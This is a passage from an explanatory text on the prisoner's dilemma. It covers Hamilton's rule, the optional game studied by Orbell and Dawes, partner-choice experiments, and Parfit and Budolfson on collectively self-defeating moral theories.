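These thresholds depend on how much a player gains by defecting, not only on whether defecting is dominant. In Bill and Rose's swap, a cap is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person, so cooperators do better if r is above 1/3, whatever the value of p. If each cap were worth only 0.1 to its owner, r would only need to be above 1/30. In general, if cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by g, cooperators do better when r is greater than c/g. Biologists call a condition of this form Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who used it in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives.

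None of this gives a player a reason to cooperate once paired with someone whose move is independent of the player's own. It shows only that people who cooperate need not end up poorer than people who defect.

### Players who can decline to play

Players may meet their own kind because they live near each other or belong to the same family. The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes proposed that this can also happen when people are free to refuse a game.

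The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the optional prisoner's dilemma. Each player can cooperate, defect or decline, and if either declines, both get a payoff between P and R. Suppose that payoff is 2. Row's best reply to a cooperator is to defect and get 5, but the best reply to a defector is to decline and get 2. Defection is therefore no longer dominant, and joint defection is no longer an equilibrium. But as Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994) point out in *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, a player who has decided to enter still does better by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other cooperates or defects.

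In the experiment in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, cooperators did not leave more often than defectors, although the paper had predicted that a group would lose more cooperators than defectors if members could leave. The payoffs here suggest a similar prediction, that the freedom to decline should drive cooperators away. If a partner who enters will cooperate with probability q, someone who intends to cooperate gains by entering only if 3q is more than 2, so q has to be above 2/3. Someone who intends to defect gains if 1 + 4q is more than 2, so q only has to be above 1/4.

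Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, suggested that people expect strangers to behave as they themselves intend to. Someone who intends to cooperate therefore offers to play, and other cooperators tend to accept, while someone who intends to defect expects defection and stays away. Under certain conditions, cooperators can then expect a higher payoff than defectors, even if nobody can tell the two apart.

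An example shows why conditions matter. Declining to play has a payoff of 2, and half the population intends to cooperate. Everyone who intends to cooperate is willing to play, and people can't tell what their partners intend.

| Intending defectors willing to play | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.40 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.63 |

Cooperators come out ahead only if fewer than about one in five of the players who intend to defect are willing to play. The defectors who decline are making a mistake, because when only 10 per cent of defectors are willing, the willing ones average 3.45 points and the others get 2. The cooperators' advantage therefore depends on most defectors being too pessimistic about other people. Orbell and Dawes argue that judging others by oneself can be reasonable, since a person's own choice is some evidence of what others will do.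 But a defector who learned how many cooperators there were would start to play.

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, tested the idea in the laboratory. When people were free to decline to play, the players earned more in total, and intending cooperators did better relative to intending defectors. This happened because intending cooperators were more willing to play, not because they could recognise and avoid defectors. The total rose because two cooperators produce more than any other pair.

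The 1994 experiment gives more detail, though its main question was whether people trust women more than men. Groups of six people sat facing each other without talking, and each person made one decision about each of the other five. They had each earned $20 by filling in a questionnaire, and could double it or lose it all. In 18 groups everyone had to play, and people cooperated in 42 to 52 per cent of their decisions, depending on the sexes of the player and the partner. In another 18 groups people could decline. They chose to play in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, and cooperated in 52 to 59 per cent of those. This is what we would expect if people who intend to defect are more likely to stay away, but people may also treat a partner better when they have chosen to play.

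### When defectors are more popular

People who can choose their partners don't necessarily choose cooperators. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell had students play five rounds with unknown partners to see how often each cooperated. Nearly three quarters never did. The students then chose partners by sight from across the room, without talking. In one version they picked in turn, so the most attractive partners were chosen first.

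| Behaviour in the first five rounds | Picked in first half, first set of sessions | Picked in first half, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperated | 56% | 62% |
| Cooperated more than twice | 19% | 21% |

Students who had never cooperated were about three times as likely to be early picks. Myagkov and Orbell had expected the students to do no better than chance, and the first result surprised them enough that they ran the second set of sessions. They concluded that defectors were better at seeming trustworthy than other people were at seeing through them. Only 27 of the 234 students had cooperated more than twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the result gives some reason to doubt Gauthier's theory and any argument that relies on cooperators finding each other. If defectors attract more cooperative partners than cooperators do, b is larger than a, and cooperators do even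 worse than if they met people at random.

Computer models also suggest that the freedom to decline to play may not produce much cooperation. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 100 players who tended to copy more successful players. The payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, with an exit payoff between 0 and 1. Before playing, pairs could make a commitment that nobody enforced. The exit option made players more willing to commit, but when commitment had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left the game. Cooperation became common when an institution paid committed players about 0.75 or more for cooperating. When the institution also paid committed players who left without defecting, some committed, collected the reward and left.

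### Self-interest as a self-defeating theory

Parfit described the theory that each person ought to do whatever makes their own life go best as "directly collectively self-defeating". In the standard game, two players who follow this theory both defect and get 1 point each, whereas they would get 3 each if neither followed it and both cooperated. So when everyone successfully follows the theory, everyone does worse by its own standard than if nobody had.

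The word "directly" distinguishes this from cases where people do badly by trying to follow a theory. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) gives the example of someone who is less happy because they think only about their own happiness and so never have real friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players do badly even though they do exactly what the theory recommends.

The word "collectively" matters because no single player does worse by following the theory. A theory would be *individually* self-defeating if following it made a person do worse by that theory's own standard. Fullhart describes a case of this kind, in which a 20-year-old nobleman on the political left knows that he will be on the right by the age of 60. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the same amount to right-wing ones.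 At each age he prefers to donate regardless of what he does at the other, but the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both. He is in a prisoner's dilemma with himself, and if he always acts on his present preferences, he does worse by those preferences at both ages.

Parfit denied that collective self-defeat refutes self-interest as a theory of individual rationality. The theory is about what each person has reason to do, and in the prisoner's dilemma each person who follows it does as well as they can, given what the other does. It would fail in its own terms only if a person did worse by following it. Like Lewis, Parfit held that a defector who gets 1 has not made a bad choice.

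Parfit thought that the same fault would be fatal to a moral theory, because moral theories are about what all of us ought to do, and he argued that ordinary morality has it. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, explains one of Parfit's examples, in which two parents can each save either their own child from a smaller harm or the other's child from a greater one. Whatever the other parent does, each protects their own child best by saving that child from the smaller harm. If both do so, both children suffer the greater harm, so the parents are in a prisoner's dilemma although neither is selfish.

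Parfit proposed changing the moral rule. Under his version, each parent would ideally save the other's child, and ought to do so if the other parent will. The rule doesn't require a parent to help when the other won't, so parents who follow it still need to know what the other will do. Hammerton notes that several critics think the change is unnecessary because ordinary morality already contains rules that prevent such cases.

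### Can morality fail in the same way?

The philosopher Mark Budolfson (2024) rejects the idea that a sound moral theory can never be collectively self-defeating. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, he imagines 1,000 people in separate booths who each choose A or B. Each person gets 99 units of good if everyone chooses A, and 100 if everyone chooses B. If the choices are mixed, anyone who chose A gets 10 and anyone who chose B loses 100,000.

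Budolfson describes a case in which everyone would be better off if they all chose B instead of A, but choosing B alone would do terrible harm for no benefit. Everyone knows this and knows that everyone else will do what is right. He argues that morality still requires each person to choose A, because the danger of choosing B is so obvious that each can expect the others to avoid it. He adds a more realistic example of a stampede, in which everyone would be safer if they all stopped at once, but anyone who stops alone will be trampled without helping anybody.

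Neither case is a prisoner's dilemma. In the booths, a person who is sure that all the others will choose B should choose B too, so the game is a kind of stag hunt. The players lack assurance about what the others will do, whereas two selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even if each were certain the other would cooperate. Defenders of Parfit can therefore say that morality doesn't direct people to the worse result, since they would also satisfy it by all choosing B. Fullhart calls theories that allow such outcomes possibly self-defeating, and reports that Parfit found this less objectionable than certain self-defeat.

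Budolfson replies that people need guidance before they know what the others have done. Suppose one person has to choose for everybody by pressing one of two buttons. Button A has a 99 per cent chance of giving everyone 99 units and otherwise gives them 10. Button B has a 1 per cent chance of giving everyone 100 and otherwise takes 100,000 from them. Morality clearly requires pressing A. Budolfson thinks the person in the booth faces the same kind of choice, except that the uncertainty is about other people rather than a machine.

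This reply depends on what each person expects of the others, and a selfish person needs much more assurance than an impartial one to choose B. Suppose the others choose independently. A selfish person should choose B only if each of the others has less than about a one in a million chance of choosing A. An impartial person has a stronger reason to choose B, because if everyone else chooses B, a single choice of A deprives each of the other 999 people of 100,000 units. An impartial person should therefore choose B if each of the others is at least 99.3 per cent likely to do so. That is still a lot to expect of 1,000 strangers who cannot communicate, so Budolfson's verdict is plausible. But people who knew each other to be that reliable would be morally required to choose B.

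Budolfson concludes that collective self-defeat is no reason to reject a moral theory, because every plausible theory is sometimes self-defeating in this way. Fullhart similarly argues that self-defeating theories in general can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a basis for criticism. Budolfson also thinks asking "But what if everyone did that?" can't settle what a person should do about problems such as climate change. If people ought to cut their emissions even when others don't, the reason must be something else, such as the harm those emissions do.

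His examples also show a limit to what Parfit's moral solutions can achieve. Even if 1,000 people in separate booths all wanted to do right, they might choose A. A trusted announcement that everyone should choose B might change their choices without fines or contracts.
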